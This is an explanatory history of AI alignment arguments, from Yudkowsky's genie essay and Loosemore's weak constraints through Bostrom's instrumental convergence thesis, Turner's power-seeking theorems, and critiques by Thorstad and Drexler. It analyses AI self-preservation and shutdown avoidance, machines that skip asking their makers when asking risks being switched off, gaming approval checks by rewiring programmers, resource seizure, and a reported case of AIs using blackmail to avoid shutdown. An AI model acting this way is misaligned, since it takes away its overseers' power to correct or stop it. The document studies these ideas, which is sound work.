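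### How long a safe wish would have to be

Yudkowsky divided genies into three kinds. A wisher can safely tell the first kind "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", because these genies judge outcomes by the same standards as the wisher. No wish is safe with the second kind, which includes the Outcome Pump. The third kind is not very powerful or intelligent.

Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that a finite message could describe every judgement a person would make. The message would be as long as the shortest computer program that would produce those judgements, a measure called Kolmogorov complexity. He said this length was not small, but gave no figure. He concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

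His reason was that nobody can tell beforehand which values a plan will affect. The user wants the mother alive, but also unburned and not traumatized. It would be acceptable for the family dog to die fetching help, though better if it survived. A stranger's death would not be acceptable, and a convicted murderer's is harder to judge.

The claim that the message is long is plausible, but the conclusion about safe wishes goes further and holds only for a genie with a great many ways to act. A device that can only unlock the building's front door needs very few instructions. Length also depends on what the recipient already contains. The short sentence "Do what I should wish for" works on a genie that already has the long description inside it.

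However, that genie has to share the wisher's values, and a machine might contain a complete description of those values without sharing any of them. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky said the essay was about what a machine must be made to want, not what it could understand.

### Loosemore's many weak constraints

Loosemore had been working on a different kind of machine. In February 2011 Kelly Anderson, a member of the Extropians' successor list, asked whether his website's recommendation of human-like minds as safer implied that humans are safe. Loosemore (2011), in *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, answered that they are not, but that a machine could use the mechanism behind human motives without copying the dangerous motives.

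In his account, a swarm of simple agents does the thinking, each constantly adjusting itself to fit its neighbours. He called this "weak constraint relaxation". A constraint is weak if the system can break it when enough others conflict with it. Someone reading a smudged letter, for example, settles on whichever letter best fits the ink, the rest of the word and the sense of the sentence, though no single clue is enough to identify it. Signals from the eye hold some agents in place, and the others adjust around them. The motivation system holds other agents in place, which steers thought towards certain aims and ways of reaching them.

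Loosemore thought people were dangerous because evolution had also given them modules for selfishness and aggression. Without those modules, he expected an "altruistic saint" with three safety properties:

- It could develop only new ideas that fitted its original wish to help people.
- If it redesigned itself, it would keep that wish, so its motives would not drift.
- Random damage would almost never make it violent, just as a cosmic ray would almost never give someone a working third arm.

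The second property resembles Bostrom's argument that a machine will protect its goals. It has the same drawback, because a slightly wrong idea of what helping means would be as stable as a correct one. The property is also hard to reconcile with Loosemore's 2005 claim that a machine could override its motives if it understood them.

Using many constraints protects against some errors. If each constraint judges a plan correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 1,000 constraints has less than a one in a billion chance of being wrong. But if there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the training has biased most of the constraints in the same direction, the machine has about a 1% chance of going wrong however many constraints it has. Loosemore argued that thousands of constraints would have to fail separately for his machine to do something terrible. He gave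 no evidence that their failures would be separate, and constraints that a machine learns from the same people or the same examples could easily share a fault.

### Bensinger's reply

In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore objected that a machine too confused to tell pleasure from a dopamine drip would be confused about everything else, including which end of a weapon to point at its enemies. He argued that such a machine would never become powerful enough to threaten anyone.

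Rob Bensinger replied on LessWrong in September 2013 with an essay whose title, "The genie knows, but doesn't care," became a slogan. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its makers wanted, probably better than they did. But its programmers have to write its first goal while it is still a "seed AI," a simple system that has not yet improved itself and is not clever enough to tell them how to write that goal. By the time it becomes a superintelligence that could tell them, it already has a goal and no reason to exchange it for theirs.

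An obvious remedy is to instruct the seed to do what its makers mean, or to become friendly once it is clever enough to know how. Bensinger answered that programmers would have to write this instruction as code too. They would need to give the seed some test for what they meant, and an error in the test would send it towards the wrong goal. He added that anyone who made a machine care about their true intentions would have solved the problem of Friendly AI rather than avoided it.

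Bensinger also thought that competence was easier to produce than kindness. A machine that is bad at engineering can learn when its bridge falls down, but nothing in the physical world corrects a bad answer to an ethical question in the same way.

His argument about timing works well against anyone who expects a finished superintelligence to repair its own goal. It is weaker if a machine comes to understand people while its makers can still change what it pursues. They could then try to connect its goal to that understanding instead of writing out a definition. Bensinger considered this approach and listed several difficulties, such as the possibility that meaning is even messier than human preferences. Those difficulties show that the approach would take work, but they don't rule it out.

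### The Maverick Nanny

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turned his objection into a longer argument. Loosemore presented the paper at a symposium at Stanford in March 2014 and posted a revised version to LessWrong the next year. The "Maverick Nanny" is Marcus's computer. The paper also attacks Yudkowsky's smiling faces and Omohundro's drives, and all three attacks rest on the same reasoning:

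1. A superintelligent machine knows that its own reasoning is fallible. Many of its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut long searches short.
2. It arrives at the dopamine plan, and its makers protest. It understands that they meant something else, and that a design error could have produced the plan.
3. It goes ahead regardless. It is therefore acting as though its conclusions could not be wrong, while knowing that they can be. Loosemore called the rule behind this behaviour the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
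4. No coherent intelligence could tolerate such a contradiction. The machine would redesign itself to remove it, and would end up governed by many weak constraints.
5. A machine that ignored evidence in this way would have done so throughout its "childhood", and so would never have become superintelligent.

The fifth step appears only in the LessWrong version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*.

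Loosemore thought his opponents were considering only what he called "Canonical Logical AI", a design that maximizes expected utility and combines the goal stack he had criticized in 2008 with knowledge stored in the same explicit form. He pointed out that nobody had built one with general intelligence, whereas about seven billion minds already ran on weak constraints. If he was right about how brains work, those minds are good evidence that his mechanism can produce intelligence but poor evidence that it is safe, since he had said in 2011 that humans are not safe.

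### Is the machine making a mistake?

Critics mostly attacked the third step. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a comment on the LessWrong version, Furcas agreed that the doctrine was crazy but denied that Yudkowsky believed it. Furcas argued that the machine Yudkowsky had in mind would listen to the protests, revise its beliefs and learn that its makers now regarded its goal as a mistake. Its behaviour would hardly change, because nobody had programmed it to want what its makers wanted.

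Loosemore replied that Omohundro had accepted "without hesitation" at the symposium that the doctrine was implicit in the machines they were all discussing. Only Loosemore's account of that conversation is on record, and Omohundro may have understood the doctrine differently.

Another commenter suggested that "value infallibility" would be a more accurate name. Evidence can show that a belief is false, but it cannot refute a final goal, because a final goal does not predict anything.

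In the replies to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Loosemore gave the example of a gardening machine whose goal is to pick some strawberries. Its planner concludes that it must use a flamethrower. The machine predicts that it will deliver smears of charcoal, and it can hear people in the kitchen protesting. Loosemore thought it ludicrous to call the machine superintelligent if it went ahead.

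Loosemore is right if the machine's goal is to deliver strawberries that people can eat. The machine itself predicts that the plan will fail, so it has a reason to drop it. But if the goal, as its programmers actually wrote it, counts charred strawberries as picked, the plan succeeds, and the people in the kitchen are complaining about something the machine is not trying to achieve. "Maximize human pleasure" has the same two readings. Choosing the drip is an error if the machine aims at pleasure as people understand it, but not if it aims at a certain brain chemistry, in which case Loosemore's contradiction does not arise.

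### Would it fail in childhood?

The fifth step is harder to dismiss because it does not need a contradiction. When commenters pressed him, Loosemore agreed that some planning mechanisms "absolutely would" produce the crazy behaviour. But he claimed that a machine with such a mechanism would make similar blunders throughout its development and would never learn enough to outsmart humanity.

One commenter on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* compared a bad goal to a bug in arithmetic. A machine programmed with faulty arithmetic gets sums wrong and never discovers this, because it checks its work with the same faulty code. The comparison explains how a fault could survive in an intelligent machine, but it also shows what is wrong with the fifth step. Bad arithmetic would spoil the machine's engineering and predictions, so the machine might well fail early, as Loosemore expected.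 A machine with a bad goal, such as one that aims at brain chemistry, can still be as good as any other at designing bridges or predicting protests.

A machine's makers might still notice during its childhood that it had the wrong goal. But that depends on the machine behaving badly while it is weak, and Yudkowsky's selfish AI behaved well at that stage.

Another commenter recalled the mathematician George Dantzig's attempt to compute an ideal diet for losing weight. The computer's answer called for 500 gallons of vinegar, which his wife, Anne, could laugh off. The program had correctly solved the problem as Dantzig wrote it. Loosemore could fairly have said that a diet program is nothing like a general intelligence, which might require the sense of context the program lacked, but neither side had a general intelligence to test this on.

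### Making the objection count

A commenter in the thread that began with Furcas complained that each side thought its preferred design too obvious to mention. Loosemore imagined a single system in which all the machine's knowledge interacts, so he wanted to know what could isolate a contradiction from the rest of the system. His critics imagined a separate goal component, which new knowledge can affect only if somebody has built a connection. Each side's conclusion more or less follows from the design it imagined.

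Discovering that its makers meant something else would therefore affect a machine differently depending on its design. The first two designs below come from that thread, and the others are Loosemore's.

| What governs the machine's choices | Effect of the discovery | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A score for how closely people's brain chemistry matches a sample | None on the goal | It forces the chemistry on everyone |
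| Whatever the programmers say will make people happy | It changes its plans | It ignores everybody except the programmers |
| A goal, plus a rule that programmers must approve each plan first | It stops if they refuse | They approve a plan they have misunderstood |
| Very many weak constraints | The objection carries some weight | Other constraints outweigh it or share a fault |

Loosemore called the approval rule "checking code". Yudkowsky had also thought a check was a good idea, but he repeated his 2001 warning that a machine aiming at its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why the machine would do that without first asking permission. The two men were describing different checks. Loosemore is right if the machine needs approval for every plan before it acts, since that includes any plan to rewire brains. But if approval only adds points to a score, Yudkowsky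 is right, because the machine can collect the points by rewiring the programmers.

Programmers would still have to specify which actions need approval. Loosemore suggested that the machine check whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them, and in the second case consult a sample of people first. A commenter doubted that programmers could locate this distinction among the machine's own concepts. Several concepts might match it on every ordinary example but differ on an important one, such as manipulating somebody purely through text.

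Loosemore answered that a system of weak constraints would automatically count manipulation as force, because manipulation is connected with deception, and deception with harm. This is plausible for a machine that has learned those connections from people. But a machine might use the connections only to predict how people will react, so its designers would need to make sure that the connections also affect its choices. Loosemore published little that would let anyone check whether his design did this. He said that the mechanisms that made it safe would also make it very powerful, and he kept most of the details private.

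### Petersen's unfinished goal

Loosemore's critics assumed that the machine had a definite final goal, even if it was the wrong one. The philosopher Steve Petersen doubted that programmers could supply one. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, which became a book chapter in 2017, pointed out how much even "maximize paperclips" leaves open. Staples might count, or clips that can never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and all the people. Programmers cannot answer every such question beforehand, so the machine must work out the rest of its goal for itself. Petersen argued that this could lead it to ethics:

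1. Learning a final goal looks impossible, because any standard for choosing between candidates would itself be the real final goal. Petersen's way out was coherence. The machine looks for the version of its goal that fits best with its beliefs and its other aims, much as people work out what happiness means for them.
2. Coherence extends over time. Petersen borrowed the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. To save money on anaesthetic she books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Someone at war with her future self is not planning coherently.
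3. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a descendant. What connects them is a shared goal, which Bostrom had called a "teleological thread".
4. The thread also runs backwards, to the people who designed the machine. To finish its goal, it should ask why they wanted paperclips, and the answer leads it to make useful ones.
5. The designers' goals are connected in turn to other people's. The machine ends up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, and Petersen thought that this plausibly *is* ethical reasoning.

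Petersen's argument improves on Henson's argument about plastic paperclips. Henson never explained why a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would take their purpose into account. Petersen's machine has a reason to find out what paperclips are for, because its goal is incomplete and their purpose could help complete it.

The fourth step is the weakest. A machine has a practical reason to want its successors to share its goal, because they will carry on its work, but it has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. A shopkeeper can hope their children will keep the family shop open and still not feel bound by what a great-grandfather wanted to sell there.

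Coherence does not fill this gap. "Anything of this shape counts as a paperclip" is simpler than "only useful paperclips count" and at least as coherent. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could aim to maximize suffering.

Petersen's model of a coherent learner was a design that Bostrom had discussed, based on work by Daniel Dewey. The machine gives each possible utility function a probability of being the right one, then maximizes the average utility, weighted by those probabilities. An invented case shows that such a machine could act against its makers' intention even when almost certain what they intended. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that only useful paperclips count, with a 0.1% chance that any paperclip counts. Running a factory scores 100 either way. Turning the planet into paperclips scores 0 if only useful ones count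 and 1,000,000 if any will do. The average is 100 for the factory and 1,000 for the planet, so the machine turns the planet into paperclips.

If the machine can ask its makers first and get a reliable answer, its average score rises to about 1,100, so it asks. If it expects a 10% chance that asking will get it switched off, the average drops to about 990, and it goes ahead without asking. A designer could prevent this by capping every score at 100, which would make the factory the best choice with or without an answer.

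A capable machine of almost any design would probably know that its reasoning is fallible and what its makers meant, because both facts help it predict what will happen. Its design determines whether either fact affects its goal. Dewey's learner, for instance, needs a "value criterion" that sets what counts as evidence about the right utility function. If the criterion refers to the makers' purposes, the machine has a reason to study them and act on what it finds. Petersen admitted that it was a mystery how anyone could specify such a criterion in detail.

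He also accepted that his argument would not apply to a goal simple enough to write down in full, such as making clips of a specified alloy, shape and size. He thought that if such a goal could drive a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble."

Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would *automatically* be ethical at about 30%. His summary has six steps, and if they are independent and equally likely, each must be about 82% likely to give that figure. The backward step seems less likely than that, at least for a machine whose designers have done nothing to make it happen.

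## The instrumental convergence thesis, its proofs and its critics, 2012 to 2026

Petersen's worry about a superintelligence with a very simple goal was already familiar. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), published in *Minds and Machines* in May 2012, describes machines that count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi for ever, or make paperclips. Bostrom used these examples to defend two theses, from which later writers took their standard terms for the arguments made on the mailing lists.

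### Bostrom's two theses

The *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to represent a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

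The obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and then do it, as Yudkowsky had believed in 1999. Bostrom could answer this without denying that moral facts exist, or even that they motivate everyone who fully understands them. A machine might plan very well but lack the faculty needed to understand moral facts, or it might understand them but have another desire strong enough to override that motivation.

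The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds, first, that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and second, that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Bostrom listed five such things, each with conditions that popular accounts tend to omit.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When the reason is weak or absent |
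|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The agent can work for its goal later | The goal does not extend into the future, or a copy would do as well |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will work for them | Changing them wins trust or saves storage, or the agent has wishes about its own goals |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better decisions | Expert advice is available, or the improvement costs too much |
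| Better technology | More output from the same inputs | Developing and learning to use it costs more than it returns |
| Resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal | The agent lacks cheap ways to collect or use them, or rivals got there first |

The reasons to acquire resources are strongest for an agent with mature technology and no serious rivals. It could launch one self-copying space probe and let the copies collect resources, so even slightly useful ones would be worth having.

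A modest goal doesn't necessarily stop a machine from seeking more resources. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check its count. Suppose it is 99% sure after the first count, and each further check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The next check raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the one after by 0.09, and so on without the gain ever reaching zero. The machine therefore keeps checking forever unless checking has some drawback. If each check has a drawback equivalent to losing 0.1 points, the machine stops after one further check, because the second would gain only 0.09.

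The machine that calculates pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation yielded the most digits. Bostrom wrote that its behaviour would take "a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits from destroying people. Yudkowsky had warned Goertzel about the same change in 2003, with the story of the selfish AI.

### What the paper took from the lists

Bostrom acknowledged some of his sources. He called Omohundro's two papers pioneering and said their underlying idea was the same as his own, but he disliked the word "drive". Filing a tax return serves many people's goals, he pointed out, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He cited Shulman on agents that change their goals to make deals. He cited a 1997 article by Chislenko in the magazine *Extropy Online* for the idea that software minds might swap memories and skills until they were more like a soup than a society. He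 also quoted a passage from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter about pulp-magazine covers on which alien monsters carry off attractive women, as though any mind would find them attractive.

He cited no mailing-list messages, not even his own 1999 message about atoms. The list discussions plausibly shaped the paper, since he took part in some of them, but nothing in it documents that. Goertzel and Wang appear in the references only as editors of the volume containing one of Omohundro's papers.

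### Two AGI engineers read the theses

Muehlhauser put the convergence argument to both editors in April 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel replied to the orthogonality thesis, "Who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He wanted to know which goals a superintelligence was *likely* to have. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which states that goals and intelligence depend heavily on each other in practice, so each level of intelligence makes some goals much more probable than others. He expected a superintelligence built to calculate pi and connected to the real world to end up with a less idiotic goal.

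Goertzel had been calling such goals stupid since January, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), where his example was a machine that reshapes every molecule in the universe into Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser objected that this goal was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals, and that a machine whose utility function favoured Mickey Mouse would probably not rewrite that function. In March Goertzel roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to arrive at if it were free to revise its top goals as it interacted with the world. He also made a practical argument that, because working from explicit goals takes a lot of computing, a real mind would run partly on other processes, which might lead it away from its original goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this.

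Muehlhauser then dropped the subject of Mickey Mouse and conceded that SIAI had never published a clear, formal argument for the "Scary Idea", at least not one that satisfied him. In April he said he was still confused about why an intelligent machine would decide that its final goal was stupid and change it.

Goertzel was right that we can't infer how probable an outcome is from the fact that it is possible, and Bostrom makes much the same point in a footnote to his paper. But Bostrom also wrote, with little support, that a pi-calculating superintelligence would "probably" be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. The Interdependency Thesis is no better supported. Even if it is true, the goals that go with high intelligence might be rich and complicated without including any concern for people.

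Goertzel also objected to the wording of the convergence thesis. He called "a wide range" of goals "somewhat weaselly", since a wide range could leave out every goal that anyone would give a machine. If Bostrom had written "nearly all feasible" goals, Goertzel would have been more willing to accept that agents would pursue the shared means, but he would have denied that the means were useful for so many goals. He thought the step from "useful" to "pursued" assumed something like natural selection. Muehlhauser replied that it assumes only planning. A system that plans will find the useful steps, including ways around rules built into it. His reply answers the objection about natural selection, but not the question of which goals the range includes.

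Pei Wang, whose own AGI project was NARS, attacked the idea of a fixed goal. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), he defined intelligence as adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources. In such a system, goals derived from experience need not follow logically from the initial ones, and may come to outweigh them. Wang therefore expected safety to depend mainly on education, as it does with children. He thought nobody could work out a theory of that education until there were "baby AGIs" to teach. He also warned that a machine with good goals could still do damage through ignorance.

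Muehlhauser accepted that instrumental goals would change with experience but expected final goals to last, because an advanced machine would have Bostrom's reason to protect them. That reason applies only to a machine that can foresee a change and prevent it. In Wang's design, the machine's goals shift as a by-product of learning, much as Henson might have argued about the paperclip machine in 2004, and it is never offered a new goal to accept or refuse. Wang's design was therefore a real exception to Bostrom's argument, but not a comforting one, since good goals could be lost as easily as bad ones, and one reader of the dialogue remarked that people are terrible at educating children.

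### Hibbard's learner and actor

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, also from 2012, treats the convergence thesis as a design problem. It describes a machine in terms of a utility function, a model of the world and the actions that score best, with no drives or instrumental goals. Taking people's computers is an "unintended instrumental action", which the machine performs only when doing so raises the score. A utility function that falls when people are worse off would not motivate the machine to take them.

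To write such a function, designers need to know what people value, and Hibbard thought only a powerful AI could learn that accurately. But a powerful AI is safe only if it already has the right values. He proposed using two agents to avoid this circularity.

1. The first, which he labelled π6, learns and does not act. It watches people while many separate "surrogate" agents, each safe and about as intelligent as a person, talk with them. It then reports a model of the world that includes a model of every person's values.
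2. The second, πm, acts. It shows a possible future to the simulated version of each person, who looks around and rates it from 0 to 1. It then combines the ratings, with extra weight on improving the lowest ones.

Hibbard proved two things about the learner. It looks for the program q that makes this product largest:

P(h | q) × 4^(−ℓ(q))

Here h is the recorded history, P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce it, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. One available program simply lists the history. If that list is n bits long, it reproduces the history with certainty and scores 4^(−n). Every longer program scores less, so the learner has to check only programs of up to n bits, and the search ends. (For a history of only 1,000 bits, that still means more than 10^300 programs.)

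The second proof shows that the learner will report its best model and take no other action. Its score depends on the program and on a history that has already ended. The learner doesn't predict what people will do with the report, so it gains nothing by influencing them.

This result is sound, but it applies only to a calculation that does not factor in its own consequences. It does not cover the surrogates or the acting agent, which do the dangerous work. The surrogates must be safe, human-level AI before the method can produce safe AI. The acting agent does predict and plan, and Hibbard said he could not prove that it would avoid every unintended behaviour.

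Hibbard did improve on his 2006 position. A person might rate permanent brain stimulation at 0.1 today but at 1 once stimulated. Robin Lee Powell had objected that a machine that counts the later rating would gain by forcing the treatment on people. Hibbard's later machine uses the rating from before the change. It also works from a fixed list of people, so it cannot raise the average by creating new ones who are easier to please.

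But fixed ratings go out of date. Hibbard thought the machine should periodically relearn people's values and update the list, and he acknowledged that this could bring back some of the risk. The paper also includes his argument to Muehlhauser that such a machine would never cause human extinction. In this design, whether that is true depends on how much a simulated person can notice in a short look around.

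### A theorem that counts goals

Neither Bostrom nor his critics had said how many goals a "wide range" included. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), better known in its 2021 version, introduced a way to count them. The paper studies *Markov decision processes*, simplified worlds with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. A *reward function* gives each state a numerical reward, and an *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

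A cut-down version of their example can be counted by hand. The agent has three possible first moves, and it cannot go back:

- Shutting down leaves it in the state Off for ever.
- Going left leads to a room with one place to stay, L.
- Going right leads to a room with two places to stay, R1 and R2.

The agent maximizes only its average reward in the long run, so it goes to whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to those states in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and each state gets the 3 in six of them.

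| First move | End states available | Orders in which it is the best move |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Off | 6 of 24 |
| Left | L | 6 of 24 |
| Right | R1, R2 | 12 of 24 |

The agent stays on in 18 of the 24 cases and goes right twice as often as left, although no order includes survival or freedom.

The proof works by swapping rewards. In any order that makes shutdown best, exchanging the rewards of Off and L makes going left best instead. Each such order therefore has a partner that doesn't favour shutdown, so shutdown is best in at most half of the orders, whatever the four rewards are. Swapping Off with R1 or R2 gives each order that favours shutdown two more partners. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), proves that avoiding shutdown is best in at least three-quarters of the orders in the original example. This share rises with more end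 states, and perhaps only one reward function in a million would make immediate death best for Pac-Man.

Turner and colleagues define a state's *power* as roughly the best reward the agent can get from that state, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2. The right-hand room has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. An agent that goes right therefore "seeks power" in this sense.

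The count gives every reordering of the rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues noted that some reorderings may be more likely than others in practice, since AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If designers assigned the reward of 3 to Off nine times out of ten, the agent would shut itself down nine times out of ten, although the count would still be 18 out of 24.

The result also requires an agent that looks ahead, because one that cared only about its next reward would have no general reason to prefer the room with more options. It covers only perfect policies in small worlds that the agent can observe completely, and trained systems are rarely perfect at anything complicated. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to carry over. But they only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, and said they did not yet understand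 formally when seeking power disempowers others.

### From useful to catastrophic

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the thesis conflates claims of very different strength. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help with many goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that many agents would pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the claim that many agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even without any risk of being caught.

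The theorem-proving machine illustrates how these claims differ. Extra computers raise its chance of finding a proof whatever weight *w* it gives to people's objections, so the first claim holds in every case. When *w* is 0.3, the machine pursues extra computers by borrowing the building's without asking, but it seizes every computer it can reach only when *w* is very low. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that real machines will have a very low *w*, which does not follow from the usefulness of computers.

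Thorstad accepts that machines will probably be misaligned to some degree, since one that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would count. But the claim that the error will be large enough to outweigh the disempowerment of humanity needs an argument. Thorstad doubts this claim partly because language models understand moral limits well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it answered no and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognise the limit, but much weaker evidence about what would govern its plans.

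Thorstad argues against the theorem with an example called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state, Off, with a large set of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. With ten such states, the hand-counted tree has 13 end states, and Dreamland is best in 10 out of 13 cases, or 77%. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose to count sheep for ever. If Turner and colleagues accept this, designers have an easy way to make machines harmless. If they reply that a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same, they can no longer infer much from shutdown being a single state.

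This is a serious problem for the counting argument, because it shows that the result depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. It does less damage to Omohundro's simpler argument. A robot that wants to play chess can't play in Dreamland either, so it has a reason to stay out no matter how many states there are. But this argument covers only agents that want something done in the outside world.

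Thorstad adds that an agent maximizes its own values, not reorderings of them. If a machine assigns shutdown a value of 3, the other 18 orders do not affect what it does. They would matter if slightly different training could easily have produced them, but the theorem does not cover how training works.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a related criticism under the name "instrumental divergence". Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are picked at random and asks which choices rationality would then favour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the result as biases towards some choices but no guarantees. Thorstad says one of these biases is towards keeping options open. Gallow denies that this bias leads directly to disempowering people, because a world with fewer agents to deal with may offer fewer options.

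Even a real bias can be little help in predicting what an agent will do. Suppose an agent has ten plans, all equally likely at first, and a bias makes the takeover plan twice as likely as each of the others. Its probability rises from 10% to about 18%, so the agent will probably do something else. But small probabilities add up across many agents. If 100 machines each had an independent 1% chance of attempting a takeover, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 63%. Both calculations assume known starting probabilities, and random desires are a poor guide to the desires of machines that people have trained for a purpose.

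In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but argues that options can't always be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's final goals. A shipping company and a laboratory, for instance, are useful for different things. This is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that controls everything has both the company and the laboratory. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more predictive for such agents. This agrees with Bostrom, whose strongest cases also involved agents without rivals.

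*The Veto Variable* tries to avoid any assumptions about how goals are distributed. It uses premises about an agent's persistence to derive that people's ability to override the agent is a disadvantage to it, whatever its goal. These premises cannot cover every agent. Yudkowsky's 2001 design, for example, would welcome a correction as information about its real target. The paper also concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction."

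### Drexler's AI without wants

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks capable AI doesn't need persistence. Henson, who had once expected the paperclip machine to move on to report covers, forwarded Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) to the successor of the Extropians list on 21 November 2025. He also asked what could go wrong with an AI he had written about, whose main motive was to be well regarded.

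Drexler argues that people expect intelligent things to protect themselves because every intelligence they have known came from evolution, which removed whatever failed to survive. Training instead adjusts a model's numerical parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and the system's survival is not part of the target. He says this produces "responsive agency" by default, meaning intelligence that a system applies when someone gives it a task or a role.

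Without rejecting Bostrom's thesis, Drexler points out that it applies only to systems that *act* on final goals, not to those that merely reason about them. He also lists ways that systems could come to act on such goals. Models learn from text by people who want to live and gain power, and may reproduce that behaviour when the context calls for it. Reinforcement learning or careless design could also create lasting goals. He regards these as specific risks that designers can reduce, rather than as a drive built into intelligence itself.

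For large projects he proposes an arrangement much like an ordinary organization. Some models draft alternative plans and others assess them. People choose among the plans, further models carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others monitor the results. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he sums up the outlook by calling AI "a resource, not a thing". He worries more about systems that harm people by pleasing them, as social media has done by maximizing engagement.

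John Clark replied on the list the next day that AIs had already resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off. Drexler's essay allows for such cases, as imitation or as the result of particular training, so they do not refute him, but they do show that an AI's default behavior can't be relied on as a safeguard.

The best reply to Drexler predates his essay. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that systems skilled at long tasks tend to want things in a behaviourist sense, which concerns what a system does, not what it feels. A system that runs a project for a year has to notice setbacks and find ways around them. From outside, that persistence looks like wanting the project to succeed, and being switched off halfway is one more setback to get around. A critic objected that a system might be excellent at answering "Which action would maximize Y?" without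 wanting Y.

That objection shows that planning can be separated from wanting, which is enough to make Drexler's arrangement possible. It doesn't show that people will keep the two separate. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Drexler and others that the pressure towards consistent choices also pushes systems towards pursuing goals. Even a sympathetic guide, *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, notes that he doesn't cover what happens where people want agents. An owner who has to approve every step of a year-long project has a strong reason to let the system proceed without approval.

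Separating the planner from the decision also leaves whoever decides to deal with implicit constraints. In Drexler's arrangement, a planner given the theorem would draft plans A, B and C without having a goal of carrying any of them out. Its owners would reject plan C if they read it carefully, but would still get it if they simply chose the plan with the best chance of a proof.

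## What language models do with unstated limits, 2023 to 2026

People on the mailing lists argued about machines that nobody had built. By 2023, many people were giving everyday instructions to large language models, programs trained first to predict text and then to follow requests. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, usually did what people meant, even when they left something out.

### Barnett's case against MIRI

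*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) argued that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their MIRI colleague Nate Soares more optimistic about alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue what people want. Barnett agreed that they had never expected advanced machines to lack an understanding of human values. His argument was about what he called value identification, or producing a standard that people can consult to judge how good an outcome is. A machine that understood human values might still not provide such a standard, because it might lie or stay silent.

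GPT-4 answered moral questions openly and about as sensibly as an ordinary person. Barnett thought later versions would soon provide an adequate "human value function", which programmers could in principle connect to a machine that maximizes it. He did not claim that GPT-4 itself cared about those values.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding humans, and that anyone who thought so had misread him. Barnett answered that he had never attributed that view to Yudkowsky and had explicitly ruled out that reading. Soares was also puzzled by Barnett's argument and restated it several times before Barnett picked one version as the closest. In that version, human values had turned out to be easier to extract from human data than Soares used to think.

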